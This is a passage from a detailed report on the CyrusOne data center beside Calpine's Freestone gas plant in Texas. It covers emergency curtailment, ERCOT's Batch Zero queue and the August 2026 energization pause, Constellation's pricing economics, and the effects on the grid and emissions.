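Another term protects the customers of two local electricity cooperatives. In the worst emergencies, ERCOT orders utilities to cut off some customers, and each utility must make a share of the cuts. The commission excluded the curtailable data center load when calculating these two cooperatives' shares. Otherwise, a large load that was already off could have increased the amount they had to cut from homes and farms. A similar term at Freestone would matter to whichever utility counts the data center in its total load.

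### Whether the dispute could arise at Freestone

The Goodnight dispute could not arise in the same form at Freestone. With every unit running, the plant can produce 1,032 MW in summer, which is more than the 760 MW that the data center's two phases would draw at most. Curtailing the whole data center would therefore not cause any power to be counted twice.

A related dispute could arise when one of the two blocks is out and the plant can produce only 516 MW. CyrusOne might argue, as the Goodnight developers did, that it should have to cut only 516 MW because the arrangement cannot withhold more than that from the grid. It might say the remaining 244 MW is ordinary demand, like any other customer's. By the commission's reasoning in July, the data center would have to cut all 760 MW, because otherwise the plant's full 516 MW would not reach the grid.

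If the whole plant were down, CyrusOne's case would be stronger. The commission based its July decision on the risk that a data center would absorb the generator's output, and an idle plant has no output to absorb. But the standard condition requires a full cut when ERCOT orders one, regardless of how much the generator is producing. The exact wording of the Freestone order would probably settle the question.

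A larger campus could also revive the original dispute. Adding more than 272 MW of load would take the total above the plant's summer capacity. Neither company has announced such an expansion.

### What curtailment would return to the grid

When the data center switches off, the site's net export rises by the amount the data center was using. With both phases at full load, that is 760 MW, regardless of how much the plant is generating. The plant's output determines how much of the gain is generation freed for the grid and how much is power the site no longer draws from the grid. The table assumes that the plant's output does not change during the emergency.

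| Plant | Net export before (MW) | Net export after (MW) | Plant output released (MW) | Grid imports ended (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units running | +272 | +1,032 | 760 | 0 |
| One block out | −244 | +516 | 516 | 244 |
| Whole plant out | −760 | 0 | 0 | 760 |

Switching off Phase 1 alone at full load would return 380 MW to the grid. Switching off both phases at 80% of full load would return 608 MW. In the first months, there may be little power to return.

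Curtailment adds no capacity and only puts the grid back where it would have been if CyrusOne had never built at Freestone. However, if the plant were running at its recent average of 685 MW when the emergency began, Calpine could raise its output by up to 347 MW, provided the idle units were ready. A cold unit can take hours to start, so 30 minutes' warning would not be enough.

The September 2025 presentation by Vegas and colleagues indicates when ERCOT would call on such a site. ERCOT declares an Energy Emergency Alert when its reserves run low. The alert has three levels, and at the third ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect ordinary customers. Co-located loads must be off before then. A data center that can shut down in about five minutes can wait until the alert is under way, but one that needs 30 or 60 minutes would be told to shut down before the alert begins, when it is still uncertain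 whether an emergency will develop.

Sites that take longer to switch off would probably face more interruptions, including some that prove unnecessary. This gives CyrusOne a reason to switch off faster than the 30-minute maximum in the PUCT's rule.

In ERCOT's worked example, operators can switch off 12,000 MW of large loads. Half of that load is co-located with existing generators, and the other half has substantial backup generation. Operators switch it off in blocks of 2,000 MW, ten minutes apart, because losing too much load at once would disturb the grid's frequency. Freestone's full load of 380 MW would make up just under a fifth of one block. ERCOT would switch off all six blocks before cutting power to ordinary customers.

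Operators also need to know how much load is available to cut. The settlement meter doesn't show this because it measures only the net flow. A reading of 272 MW of exports could mean that the plant and the data center are both running at full capacity, or that the plant is at low output and the data center is using almost no power. ERCOT therefore requires live data on the data center's gross use, along with an hourly load profile and the time it needs to shut down.

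A data center can keep its servers running during curtailment if it has backup generation. On the May call, Dominguez said that some customers at Constellation's three Texas data center projects bring backup generation to cover periods of peak strain, while one has accepted full curtailment when the grid is under stress. He did not say which approach CyrusOne has chosen at Freestone. He also expected data centers to get better at moving computing jobs to other regions during a shortage. If CyrusOne installs enough generators for the whole load, its main cost in an emergency would be fuel. Otherwise, its tenants would have to stop work or move it elsewhere, with as little as half an hour to do so.

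## The Texas connection queue and the pause of August 2026

The PUCT's approval in May settled how the data center may use the Freestone plant's power, but CyrusOne also needs ERCOT's approval to energize the data center, or connect it and start drawing power. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects, and ERCOT stopped approving energization for any data center of 75 MW or more. Later that month, ERCOT (2026) told the PUCT that the pause would last until it had checked which projects qualify for Batch Zero, its first joint study of large-load requests.

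### How a large load applies

A developer applies through the local transmission company, which passes the request to ERCOT. The developer supplies a load commissioning plan, which is a schedule for raising its demand in steps to the full amount. It also supplies a computer model of how its equipment reacts to sudden changes in the grid's voltage or frequency.

ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the Batch Zero rules and describes the process they replace, in which the transmission company studied each request separately and sent the results to ERCOT for approval. In the steady-state study, engineers simulated the grid with the new load, then removed lines and plants to see whether the remaining equipment would overload. A short-circuit study checked that breakers could interrupt the largest possible fault current, and a stability study tested whether the grid would settle after a disturbance.

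Studying each project separately worked badly once many developers wanted the same capacity. Suppose an area has room for 500 MW and two developers each ask for 400 MW. Either project fits when studied alone, but when the first developer signs its agreement, the transmission company has to study the second project again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cites these repeated studies as one reason for the change to a joint study. ERCOT also blamed a growing backlog and the work of coordinating several transmission companies.

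### Why most of the queue will not be built

In June 2026, ERCOT's queue held 438 GW of requests, almost 90% of it for data centers, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). By 3 August it held 474 GW. The 36 GW increase in about six weeks equals 47 projects the size of both Freestone phases combined.

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the August total at more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand. That implies a record below 95 GW:

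474 GW ÷ 5 = 94.8 GW

Texas would need several times its present generating capacity to serve every request. No one is planning construction on that scale, and many of the requests are not firm projects. One purpose of Batch Zero is to separate out "speculative projects", according to the PUCT's announcement in San Saba News, *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*. A developer has a reason to apply at several sites if it doesn't know which will get power first, and the rules now require applicants to disclose any substantially similar requests.

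A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) estimated that by the first deadlines developers had submitted about 205 GW for Batch Zero, only 43% of the August queue. That is still more than twice ERCOT's record peak demand. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the submitted computer models by 20 August and found only about 18% acceptable on first review.

### How Batch Zero sorts projects

The PUCT approved the Batch Zero rules on 18 June 2026, and they took effect on 11 July. ERCOT puts each large load into one of three classes.

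| Class | Who qualifies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | Sites already running, projects with finished studies and firm commitments, and some co-located projects | ERCOT includes their demand in the study without evaluating it again |
| Studied load | Projects with at least one approved study, rights to their land and a financial deposit or guarantee | ERCOT allocates them an amount of power for each year |
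| Not included | All other projects | They cannot energize until a later study |

An ordinary project that has not yet energized can qualify as base load by either of two routes. On the first, the developer must have ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive and have a binding contract of at least five years with the customer that will use the power. On the second, the developer must have local government approvals and binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor. Both routes also require valid studies, control of the land and enough financial security to cover the developer's share of grid upgrades.

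A studied load needs less proof, but its developer must post $50,000 per megawatt of peak demand, or $19 million for a 380 MW project. The project also cannot plan to energize before 1 January 2028.

In return, the developer receives a schedule of how much power the grid can reliably supply in each year from 2028 to 2032. The amount cannot fall from one year to the next, so if the grid could serve 250 MW of a 380 MW project in 2028, 200 MW in 2029 and the full amount from 2030, ERCOT would reduce the 2028 figure to 200 MW. For a project of that size, ERCOT would also cut any allocation below 100 MW to zero.

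ERCOT has to deliver the results by 9 April 2027. Developers then have 30 days to sign an interconnection agreement, after which ERCOT refines the list of power lines and other equipment the accepted projects need.

A developer can get more than its firm allocation if it agrees to reduce its use when instructed. The site must then be able to drop to that allocation. Another option is open to a data center that has generators on its site and accepts a limit on what it draws from the grid. ERCOT models those generators as exporting nothing, so this option would suit a data center that builds its own plant better than one beside Freestone.

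### The separate route for co-located projects

Co-located projects have a much easier route to base-load status. The companies must have applied to the PUCT for net metering under section 39.169 by 4 March 2026. By 24 July, the local utility also had to confirm to ERCOT that the developer had made the required disclosures and posted security for any grid upgrades the project required. If the study found no upgrades were needed, the security is zero.

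This route does not require a signed tenant, a construction contract or equipment orders. That difference could matter at Freestone, where neither a tenant nor a firm commitment to the second phase is public. ERCOT models a project that takes this route at the peak demand stated in the PUCT case for every year of the study. For Freestone that would be 760 MW, so the study would include both phases even if CyrusOne delayed the second for years.

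Freestone very probably met the March deadline, although ERCOT's rules do not list the projects that did. If Calpine had applied after 4 March, ERCOT's study and the PUCT's decision would have taken at most nine weeks, because the PUCT probably decided on 7 May. The second Goodnight data center took more than six months. It applied on 9 January, according to White & Case, and the PUCT decided in late July.

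If the Freestone data center had missed the deadline, it would have become a studied load at best, with no power before 2028, unless it qualified as base load by another route.

### The governor's directive

Abbott told the PUCT and ERCOT to complete a "comprehensive verification and audit" before any data center project moved forward. Projects that did not comply would be refused a connection. According to Greenberg Traurig, one of his reasons was that some data centers had not answered an earlier PUCT survey about their power and water use.

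The information he demanded goes well beyond the grid. Each developer has to disclose:

- tax incentives, grants and other public money it has received or expects;
- its yearly and peak electricity use, and any generation it is building or buying on site;
- its water sources, water use and cooling technology;
- what it is doing about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors;
- who owns and controls the project.

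The question about electricity is awkward for a site like Freestone, which relies on an existing plant instead of new generation.

ERCOT responded within hours. Its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) said ERCOT would miss the rules' 7 August deadline for telling utilities how it had classified each project. On 10 August, ERCOT asked the PUCT for permission to classify projects conditionally by 31 August and keep them moving through its stability studies. The PUCT agreed that ERCOT could continue processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

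The stop on energization had a more immediate effect. ERCOT counted 17 data centers and cryptocurrency sites that had finished every other step and were due to energize by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand over five years is 6,608 MW. Other large loads, such as factories, could still get approval, and so could data centers smaller than 75 MW.

*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) gave a much higher early estimate of the load that could be delayed. It also reported a warning from the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could cost projects as much as $15 billion. That warning came two weeks before ERCOT presented its timetable. The 49.8 GW is more than seven times the load that ERCOT counted as waiting only for permission to energize, so the two figures should not be treated as measures of the same delay.

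### What the audit checks, and when it ends

ERCOT divided the work into two reviews. The first checks whether each large load that has not energized meets the Batch Zero criteria. ERCOT sends questions through the utilities, can ask for contracts, purchase orders or bank statements, and may inspect some sites that want power before 1 April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies. A project that fails the check or does not respond loses its place in Batch Zero.

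The second review collects the information on water, public money and effects on neighbors. It also covers medium-sized data centers (25 to 75 MW), of which ERCOT had counted 157 in April. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 sites in total (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

ERCOT scheduled both reports for 10 December 2026 and their presentation to the PUCT for 17 December. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* noted that ERCOT would not approve any large data centers until after the November midterm elections.

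The pause may not end for every project as soon as the reports are finished. ERCOT tied the end of the pause to the first review, which covers eligibility. In its August presentation, ERCOT said that projects failing that review would be disqualified, but for the second review it promised only a confidential list of projects that did not respond. Abbott threatened in his directive to refuse connections more broadly. In December, the PUCT may have to decide whether a project with valid studies and financing can lose its connection over answers about water or noise.

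### Did the directive change policy?

Lawyers who advise developers interpreted the directive in different ways. Thornton and Warner (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, saw it as the culmination of growing skepticism among business-friendly Texas politicians about data centers' costs and tax incentives, and thought it created immediate uncertainty for the industry. Pillsbury emphasized continuity more, describing the result as a stronger version of the existing tests of whether a project is ready.

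The continuity argument has good support in the June rules, which already allowed ERCOT to demand evidence for a developer's sworn statements, visit sites and remove projects over false claims. The date for the study results also stayed the same, though Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* added "(yet)" when it noted this in August.

For a project still waiting for its study, the audit mostly enforced rules that the PUCT had approved six weeks earlier. The audit did change things for a project ready to energize, because the June rules contained no general stop on approvals. Freestone was much closer to being ready to energize than to waiting for its study.

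On its August earnings call, Constellation said it was taking part in Batch Zero and expected the state to clarify the details soon, according to a Chinese-language summary in StatementDog's *Constellation Energy Corp (CEG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Howland (2026), in *Existing power plants are ‘bedrock’ in supplying data centers*, reported that the company expected the process to resume without "meaningful delay". That forecast was fairly accurate for the study, since ERCOT did not ask to move the study's April deadline, but less accurate for energization, which ERCOT stopped for at least four months. Constellation has three data center projects in Texas, so its general statement about Batch Zero does not establish the status of Freestone.

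### Technical and contractual requirements

Grid operators worry about large data centers partly because they can suddenly stop drawing power from the grid. When a fault makes the voltage dip, a data center's protection equipment may switch the servers to batteries. If several sites do this at once, the grid has too much generation. Staying connected through such a dip is called ride-through, and ERCOT needs accurate models of a site's equipment to predict whether the site will stay connected.

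The Batch Zero rules also limit how much load a single failure may cut off. The limit is 1,000 MW for certain standard types of fault, including the loss of one line, and it applies to co-located sites that net their use against a plant. Freestone's two phases are within the limit even if they share one connection, but another 240 MW on that connection would reach it.

Co-located sites need breakers that can disconnect the data center without disconnecting any of the plant's generators. The company that represents the site in ERCOT's market must be able to have them opened remotely. These breakers would let the plant keep exporting power during curtailment.

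The PUCT adopted separate standards for large-load connections on 18 September 2026. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet their energization milestones. Under the Batch Zero rules, the developer of a studied load must sign an agreement that meets the PUCT's standards before accepting an allocation. The co-located route does not require this agreement, so the September standards probably affect Freestone less than they affect a data center with its own new connection.

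### Where the two Freestone phases stand

| | Phase 1, 380 MW | Phase 2, 380 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Net metering | Approved in May 2026 | Approved in May 2026 |
| Batch Zero | Probably base load | Probably base load, as part of the same 760 MW |
| August audit | Applies unless already energized | Applies |
| Power due | Fourth quarter of 2026, by the May forecast | No date in the February announcement |

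The Phase 1 date is Dominguez's forecast for power at the substation, and it can be checked against ERCOT's calendar. Every large load must go through a quarterly stability assessment before it energizes. Projects that qualified by 1 August 2026 could expect power in the first quarter of 2027, and those that qualified by 1 November in the second. To get power in the fourth quarter of 2026, Freestone would therefore have had to qualify by about 1 May, a few days before the PUCT approved its net metering.

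If Freestone met that date, it should be one of the 17 projects that ERCOT held at the last step, though ERCOT has not published their names. If it qualified in the following round instead, its earliest date was already the first quarter of 2027, so the pause may have delayed it little or not at all.

The fourth-quarter forecast now looks doubtful. The PUCT is due to receive the audit on 17 December, which would leave two weeks in the year for ERCOT to approve the load and Calpine to connect it. Early 2027 is more likely, provided Freestone passes the eligibility check and the PUCT does not extend the pause.

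A delay of a few weeks might not hold up the computing, because interior work on DFW20B is due to continue until August 2027. But no one can test equipment in the buildings until power reaches the substation.

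## What Constellation sells and what CyrusOne gets

Neither company has published a price for Freestone, but Constellation has told investors that it assumes deals of this type will earn a premium of $10 to $25 per megawatt-hour over the ordinary price of electricity. If the data center's first phase ran at 80% of its 380 MW maximum, that premium would total roughly $27 million to $67 million a year. CyrusOne would pay it mainly to get power sooner.

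### The parts of the package

Constellation's *Earnings Conference Call First Quarter 2026* (2026), a set of investor slides, defines Powered Land as "shovel ready data center sites with power, permits and direct connectivity". The site can be next to an existing plant or have its own grid connection. Constellation lists two requirements: enough land bordering the plant, and a local utility that can approve and serve a large new load quickly enough to compete with other sites.

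A seller can charge for each part of such a package in several ways.

| Part | Ways to charge for it | What is known at Freestone |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Sale price or rent | CyrusOne is buying Phase 2 land from local owners |
| Grid access | One-off fee, or a yearly charge per megawatt reserved | Included in both phases, at an undisclosed price |
| Site equipment | Customer pays for construction, or seller builds and recovers the cost over time | Included in both phases, with no public split of the cost |
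| Electricity | Fixed price, market price plus a premium, or fuel cost plus a fee | "Access to power", with no public pricing terms |

Land may be the least important part of the Freestone agreement. In February, Constellation left it out of its list of what CyrusOne would receive. CyrusOne is buying the Phase 2 land from neighboring owners, so Calpine probably earns little or nothing from that land. The connection next to it makes the land worth more to a data center developer, and Calpine can charge for the connection.

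How Calpine charges for grid access determines who loses money if the data center fills slowly. CyrusOne would pay the same amount whether its buildings are full or empty under a yearly charge per megawatt reserved, while a charge per megawatt-hour used would make Calpine's income depend on how much power the data center uses. Many power contracts combine the two through a "take-or-pay" clause, which requires the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less.

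The site equipment includes the substation under construction. Calpine could pay for it and add the cost to CyrusOne's monthly bills, or CyrusOne could pay for it directly. The choice matters most if the project stops early, because a substation built for one customer has little use without that customer.

Electricity is the hardest part to price because a gas plant's costs change with the price of gas. If the electricity price were fixed, Calpine would bear the risk of rising gas prices unless it also fixed its gas costs. If CyrusOne paid the market price plus a premium, it would bear the risk of high power prices. The companies could also use a tolling agreement, in which CyrusOne would pay for the fuel and pay Calpine a fee to turn it into electricity.

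Constellation's executives have a reason to avoid locking in a low price for many years. In the *CEG Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), they told analysts that power for delivery in Texas from 2028 onward was too cheap. Andrew Novotny, one of the executives, thought prices reflected only 10,000 to 15,000 MW of new large loads and would come under upward pressure if the figure reached 30,000 MW. A seller who believes this would prefer a price that follows the market, but might accept a fixed price with a large enough premium.

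CyrusOne may contract for some of its electricity from elsewhere, even if most of it physically comes from Freestone. Dominguez said on the same call that customers in Powered Land deals beside gas plants have full access to the grid, so they can sign a separate contract for nuclear power. He said Constellation was working with customers on such offers, but not whether CyrusOne was one of them. Constellation owns part of the output of the South Texas Project, a nuclear station in the state.

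### The earlier project at Thad Hill

CyrusOne and Calpine had tried the model before, at the Thad Hill Energy Center, a Calpine gas plant in Bosque County. They announced a first agreement, for 190 MW, at the end of July 2025. The data center was already under construction, and they expected it to be operating by the fourth quarter of 2026. A second agreement later in 2025 added 210 MW, bringing the total to the 400 MW that Constellation cited in its Freestone announcement. Dallas Innovates put the cost of the campus at $1.2 billion.

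The order of events was different at Freestone, where CyrusOne broke ground four months after the power agreement.

In its May slides, Constellation reported 780 MW as signed, "with exclusivity for an incremental 380 MWs". Its February headline had described the combined total, more than 1,100 MW, as "under contract". The signed amount equals the 400 MW at Thad Hill plus Freestone's first phase. Constellation therefore treats Freestone's second phase as less than a signed supply agreement, at least in its detailed presentations to investors.

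The Thad Hill data center's connection to the grid is less clear. By the end of May 2026, the PUCT had approved only two net metering arrangements with existing plants under SB 6, at Goodnight and Freestone. An application for Thad Hill may have been among the three still pending. The data center may instead have its own metered connection, which would still fit Constellation's definition of Powered Land. Calpine may also have registered the load together with the plant before the law's cutoff of 1 September 2025, a month after the first agreement.

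Whichever arrangement applies, the August pause covers any data center of 75 MW or more that still needed approval to energize. Thad Hill can keep its fourth-quarter date only if ERCOT approved the load before 3 August. Otherwise it will have to wait, like Freestone, and CyrusOne will have two Texas campuses that can't start earning revenue on time.

### What Constellation has told investors

On 31 March 2026, Constellation (2026) gave investors an earnings forecast to 2029 that assumed it would sign no further data center deals. It then listed possible additions and updated the list in the May slides. Two of these additions allow a direct comparison between gas and nuclear power.

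| Possible addition, per 1,000 MW | Gas Powered Land | Nuclear contract |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed premium per megawatt-hour | $10–$25 | $20–$50 |
| Added earnings per share in 2029 | $0.20–$0.50 | $0.40–$1.00 |
| Added free cash flow per year | $75–$175 million | $125–$325 million |

Constellation labels the figures illustrative and warns that the additions it lists can't necessarily all be summed. The figures are assumptions about future deals, and the company has not disclosed whether Freestone falls within the range, or where.

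The two premiums also start from different prices. The nuclear premium starts from the level at which a federal tax credit stops topping up a reactor's revenue, which was $44.75 per megawatt-hour in 2026. With 2% inflation, that level would be $49.88 in 2029, so a premium of $20 to $50 implies a total price of about $70 to $100. Constellation does not specify a starting price for gas, but the most natural reading is that CyrusOne or a similar customer would pay $10 to $25 more than Calpine could get for the same electricity on the market.

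Applied in proportion to Freestone's first phase, Constellation's range gives:

0.38 × $0.20 = $0.08 and 0.38 × $0.50 = $0.19 per share

Together, both phases would give $0.15 to $0.38 per share. Constellation forecasts $11.40 to $11.90 per share in 2029 from what it calls base earnings, the steadier part of its profits. The first phase would equal about 0.6% to 1.7% of that. It may already be in the forecast, since Calpine signed it in February and the forecast excludes only further deals. The second phase is more likely to add to it.

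Constellation could also profit by running its gas plants more. Its combined-cycle and cogeneration plants produced 47.1% of their maximum possible output in the first quarter of 2026. The May slides assume an average gain of $20 per megawatt-hour from extra running, measured by the spark spread, which is the price of electricity minus the cost of the gas burned to make it. At Freestone, raising average output by one percentage point of summer capacity would add about 90,000 megawatt-hours a year:

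1,032 MW × 8,760 hours × 1% × $20 = $1.8 million

That is small compared with the possible premium. Running the plant harder would bring a large gain only with a much bigger increase in output, which the data center's new demand does not guarantee.

Constellation has been less specific about the length of these contracts. The slides refer only to a "long-term agreement". In March, Dominguez described a range of gas deals. At one end are deals that offer data center customers speed and a grid connection, and at the other are long-term capacity and reliability agreements for other customers. His description suggests that the connection is at least as important as the long-term supply of electricity in deals like Freestone, but it doesn't rule out a contract of 15 or 20 years.

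### An illustrative revenue sum

A year has 8,760 hours. The load factor is a site's average use as a share of its maximum, so at a load factor of 80% the first phase would use:

380 MW × 8,760 hours × 80% = 2.66 million MWh

The table multiplies that quantity, and the equivalents for a half-filled and a full data center, by the lowest and highest premiums in Constellation's assumed range. Neither premium is known to be a term of the Freestone contract.

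| Load factor | Energy used per year | Revenue from a $10 premium | Revenue from a $25 premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.66 million MWh | $16.6 million | $41.6 million |
| 80% | 2.66 million MWh | $26.6 million | $66.6 million |
| 100% | 3.33 million MWh | $33.3 million | $83.2 million |

A second phase of the same size and on the same terms would double these amounts.

The total bill would be much larger than the premium because it would also include the electricity itself. At a load factor of 80%, every $10 per MWh in the electricity price adds another $26.6 million to annual revenue. But Calpine would spend part of that revenue on gas, and it could have earned a similar amount by selling the power to someone else. The premium is therefore a better measure of Calpine's gain from the agreement than total revenue is. Any cost of extra equipment at the site would reduce that gain.

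Rayburn Country Electric Cooperative owns a quarter of the plant, so Calpine may not receive the whole premium. If Rayburn received a quarter of it, Calpine's share at a load factor of 80% would fall to between $20 million and $50 million. Calpine might keep the whole premium if the contract covers only its own share of the output, or if CyrusOne pays mainly for land and equipment that Rayburn does not own.

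Constellation's figures fit the 100% row best. A $10 premium on 1,000 MW for every hour of the year would bring in $87.6 million. After tax at 26%, the rate Constellation uses elsewhere in its slides, that is $0.18 per share across 361 million shares. This is close to the $0.20 at the bottom of Constellation's range, while a load factor of 80% would give $0.14. For the top of the range, the same calculation gives $0.45 at full load and $0.36 at 80%, compared with Constellation's $0.50.

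Constellation may have rounded up or expected to have fewer shares by 2029, since it is buying some back. Or it may expect customers to pay for all the megawatts they reserve, including those they don't use. If Freestone works that way, Calpine's income would not depend on how fast CyrusOne fills the buildings.

### The rise in the shares

The shares had risen as much as 4% by late morning in New York on 9 February, when Bloomberg Government carried the news. They may have closed at a different level.

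Even so, the rise was large for a deal of this size. At the top of Constellation's assumed range, both phases together would add $0.38 per share, or 3.3% of the lowest forecast for base earnings in 2029. The first phase alone would add half that. Investors who bought on the news may have expected a better price for Freestone, or taken the deal as a sign that Calpine could repeat it at other plants. Constellation encouraged the second idea in May, when it told investors it had sites available for similar transactions. The shares may also have risen for reasons unrelated to CyrusOne.

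Constellation bought back shares in the spring at an average of about $285, but by 25 November they had fallen to $235.28 (24/7 Wall St., *Constellation Energy Falls to $235.28, Undercutting Its Prior Annual Low*, 2026). That was about a third below their value when the Calpine purchase closed in January. The Freestone contract is too small to explain a fall of that size, and it was probably too small to explain the whole February rise.

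### How the nuclear contracts differ

Constellation's long-term contracts to sell nuclear power to technology companies disclose more about the buyer or the terms than the Freestone agreement does. Its 20-year contracts from autumn 2026 are with Amazon and Google, which need the power for their own computing. The named customer at Freestone is CyrusOne, a developer that will lease its buildings to someone else.

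Earlier in the year, Constellation had signed nuclear contracts without naming the buyers. Constellation (2026) told investors in August that these contracts cover about 920 MW, average 18.5 years and are with investment-grade customers, which credit-rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default. According to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026), each contract runs for 15 to 20 years and starts between 2029 and 2032.

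| | Freestone, Phase 1 | Microsoft's nuclear contract | Nuclear contracts reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | CyrusOne, for an unnamed tenant | Microsoft | Unnamed investment-grade customers |
| Fuel | Natural gas | Nuclear | Nuclear |
| Length | Undisclosed | 20 years | 15 to 20 years |
| Start | Power forecast for late 2026 | Plant due to restart in the second half of 2027 | 2029 to 2032 |

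Dominguez said the names were missing because Constellation lets its customers decide how and when to disclose their agreements, so that they can protect their purchasing strategies. The same policy could explain why Freestone's tenant and price are undisclosed. It explains the missing contract length less well, because Constellation gave an average length for the nuclear contracts without identifying anyone. Constellation's *Form 8-K* (2026) also discloses that a battery beside one of its Californian gas plants has a 15-year contract with the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. However, Constellation had only one new agreement to report at Freestone, so an average would have revealed that contract's length.

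The contracts also meet different needs. A company can buy nuclear power under a virtual power purchase agreement, a financial contract that settles the difference between an agreed price and the market price. The buyer's data center can be far from the reactor but still needs its own grid connection. Freestone provides a connection, but a gas plant cannot supply carbon-free electricity, which helps explain why Constellation assumes a nuclear premium twice as large.

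The Freestone deal adds no generating capacity by itself. Neither does a contract for the output of a reactor that is already running, however long it lasts. Microsoft's contract brings generation back to the grid because it supports the restart of a closed reactor. In the PJM market, where new rules may require large customers to help cover peak demand, Constellation has offered to pair its existing reactors with new batteries, gas plants and reactor upgrades. It has announced no such addition as part of the CyrusOne deal.

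### What CyrusOne gets, and what it risks

CyrusOne gets a site that can probably have power years sooner than one that needs new transmission lines. The Freestone project also has an easier route through Batch Zero, with no need to show a signed tenant. These advantages are valuable to a developer because its customers want computing capacity quickly and it earns no rent from a building without electricity.

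CyrusOne might also pay a premium because building a new plant is expensive. Dominguez estimated in March that a new combined-cycle gas plant costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, up from an earlier estimate of $2,500. At that price, 380 MW would cost $1.14 billion. If the owner wanted a return of 10% a year, roughly the minimum Constellation seeks on its own investments, the plant would have to earn $114 million a year after fuel and operating costs. Spread over the 2.66 million megawatt-hours in the example, that is about $43 per megawatt-hour.

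The assumed Powered Land premium is well below that. The comparison makes Freestone look somewhat cheaper than it is, because CyrusOne would pay the premium on top of an electricity price that already covers some of the cost of owning a plant. But a private plant would also need spare units for reliability, and CyrusOne would have to wait for the turbines. Using an existing plant is therefore likely to be cheaper and faster, if the tenant can accept having to switch off in emergencies.

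CyrusOne will earn its income by leasing the buildings. Landlords of large data centers usually charge rent for the space and its electrical capacity and pass the cost of electricity on to the tenant. If CyrusOne does this at Freestone, the tenant will pay most or all of Calpine's premium. CyrusOne would still be responsible to Calpine if the tenant left or if the lease ended before the power agreement did.

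That risk is greatest before the campus has a tenant. CyrusOne's planned three-building campus costs $1.5 billion. If its capital costs 8% a year, finished but empty buildings would cost it $120 million a year, or $10 million a month, before maintenance and any payments to Calpine. This is more than the largest annual premium in the table above, so an empty campus would hurt CyrusOne much more than a somewhat expensive power contract.

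CyrusOne may have avoided this risk already. It lists "build-to-suit" among its services, meaning that a developer designs a building for a particular customer, who has usually committed to it in advance. The large interior fit-out planned for one of the Freestone buildings would make sense for such a customer. The tenant is not paying for that work, but a landlord can pay for a fit-out and recover the cost through rent. The fit-out could also be a standard interior that CyrusOne expects to lease to whichever customer comes first.

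Building in phases limits CyrusOne's possible loss because it can fill the first three buildings before spending heavily on the second phase. The exclusive agreement may keep the remaining 380 MW available in the meantime. How much this protects CyrusOne depends on whether it must pay to hold that power, and for how long. The ERCOT pause could also delay energization of the first phase, which would cost one of the companies money even if both had done their work on time. The contract presumably specifies which company would bear that cost, but neither has disclosed the terms.

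## Effects on other electricity users and on emissions

At full load, the data center's first phase would use 380 MW that the Freestone plant could otherwise send to the grid, and neither company has announced a new plant to replace it. The effect on other customers is probably small for now because Texas has spare generating capacity in most hours. It would grow if many data centers made similar deals before new plants were ready. Generating the electricity for the first phase would release about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

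### Testing the companies' claim

Constellation said in February that electricity would keep flowing to the regional grid and that the agreement would ensure reliability for all customers. The first claim is true, since the site can still export 652 MW with every unit running and Phase 1 at full load, but the grid would get less electricity than before. If the plant kept producing its recent average of 685 MW and Phase 1 averaged 80% of its maximum load, net exports would fall by 44%, to 381 MW. With both phases at 80%, they would fall to 77 MW.

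A power company cannot guarantee the reliability promised in the second half of the statement, because reliability depends on the whole grid. The best support for that promise is the data center's duty to switch off in a grid emergency, but this does not help when supply is tight and ERCOT does not expect an emergency. The data center can then keep running while everyone pays higher prices.

Large loads can also cause problems when they disconnect from the grid. At a University of Texas symposium covered by S&P Global, utilities described incidents in which large loads disconnected and did not reconnect, which distorted prices and raised concerns about reliability.

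This project alone is too small to determine whether Texas has enough power. The 380 MW first phase equals 0.45% of the 83,679 MW peak demand that ERCOT (2025) recorded in September 2025. ERCOT also estimated a less than 1% chance that it would have to declare an emergency that November.

### The objection to using an existing plant

Freestone already supplied the grid, so a large new user leaves less power for others unless someone builds more supply. SB 6 addresses this concern. Vegas and colleagues told ERCOT's board that the law requires a study of the "removal of generation" in each such case, even though the plant keeps running.

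Texas's independent market monitor, the consulting firm Potomac Economics, appears to have gone further and proposed a "resource adequacy constraint", which would delay large loads when there was not enough generation to serve them. Collins (2026), in *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*, listed this among the points on which ERCOT disagreed with the monitor. Under such a rule, the wait for power at Freestone could have depended on how fast other companies built power plants, as well as on the local power lines.

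In *Can ERCOT's Energy Supply Keep Pace with Soaring Demand Appetite?*, the consultancy Ascend Analytics also doubts that supply can keep up. It estimates that the power plants in ERCOT's queue could support less than 40 GW of a large-load backlog of more than 450 GW. It expects a supply shortage to limit how many data centers connect and keep the market tight.

The objection is strongest when demand is high. On a hot evening with high prices, Calpine would probably have run Freestone at full output anyway, so another plant has to replace every megawatt that CyrusOne takes. The objection is much weaker on a mild, windy night, when half the plant might otherwise have stood idle.

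### The case for using it

Defenders of co-location can reply that the data center would have come to Texas anyway. Ascend Analytics calls data center demand "functionally infinite". If Ascend is right that supply sets the limit, a data center at Freestone mostly takes the place of another one and hardly changes total demand.

This reply conflicts with the deal's main selling point, speed. If co-location lets CyrusOne connect in 2027 instead of 2030, for example, the grid has to serve its load for three extra years when new plants are hard to get.

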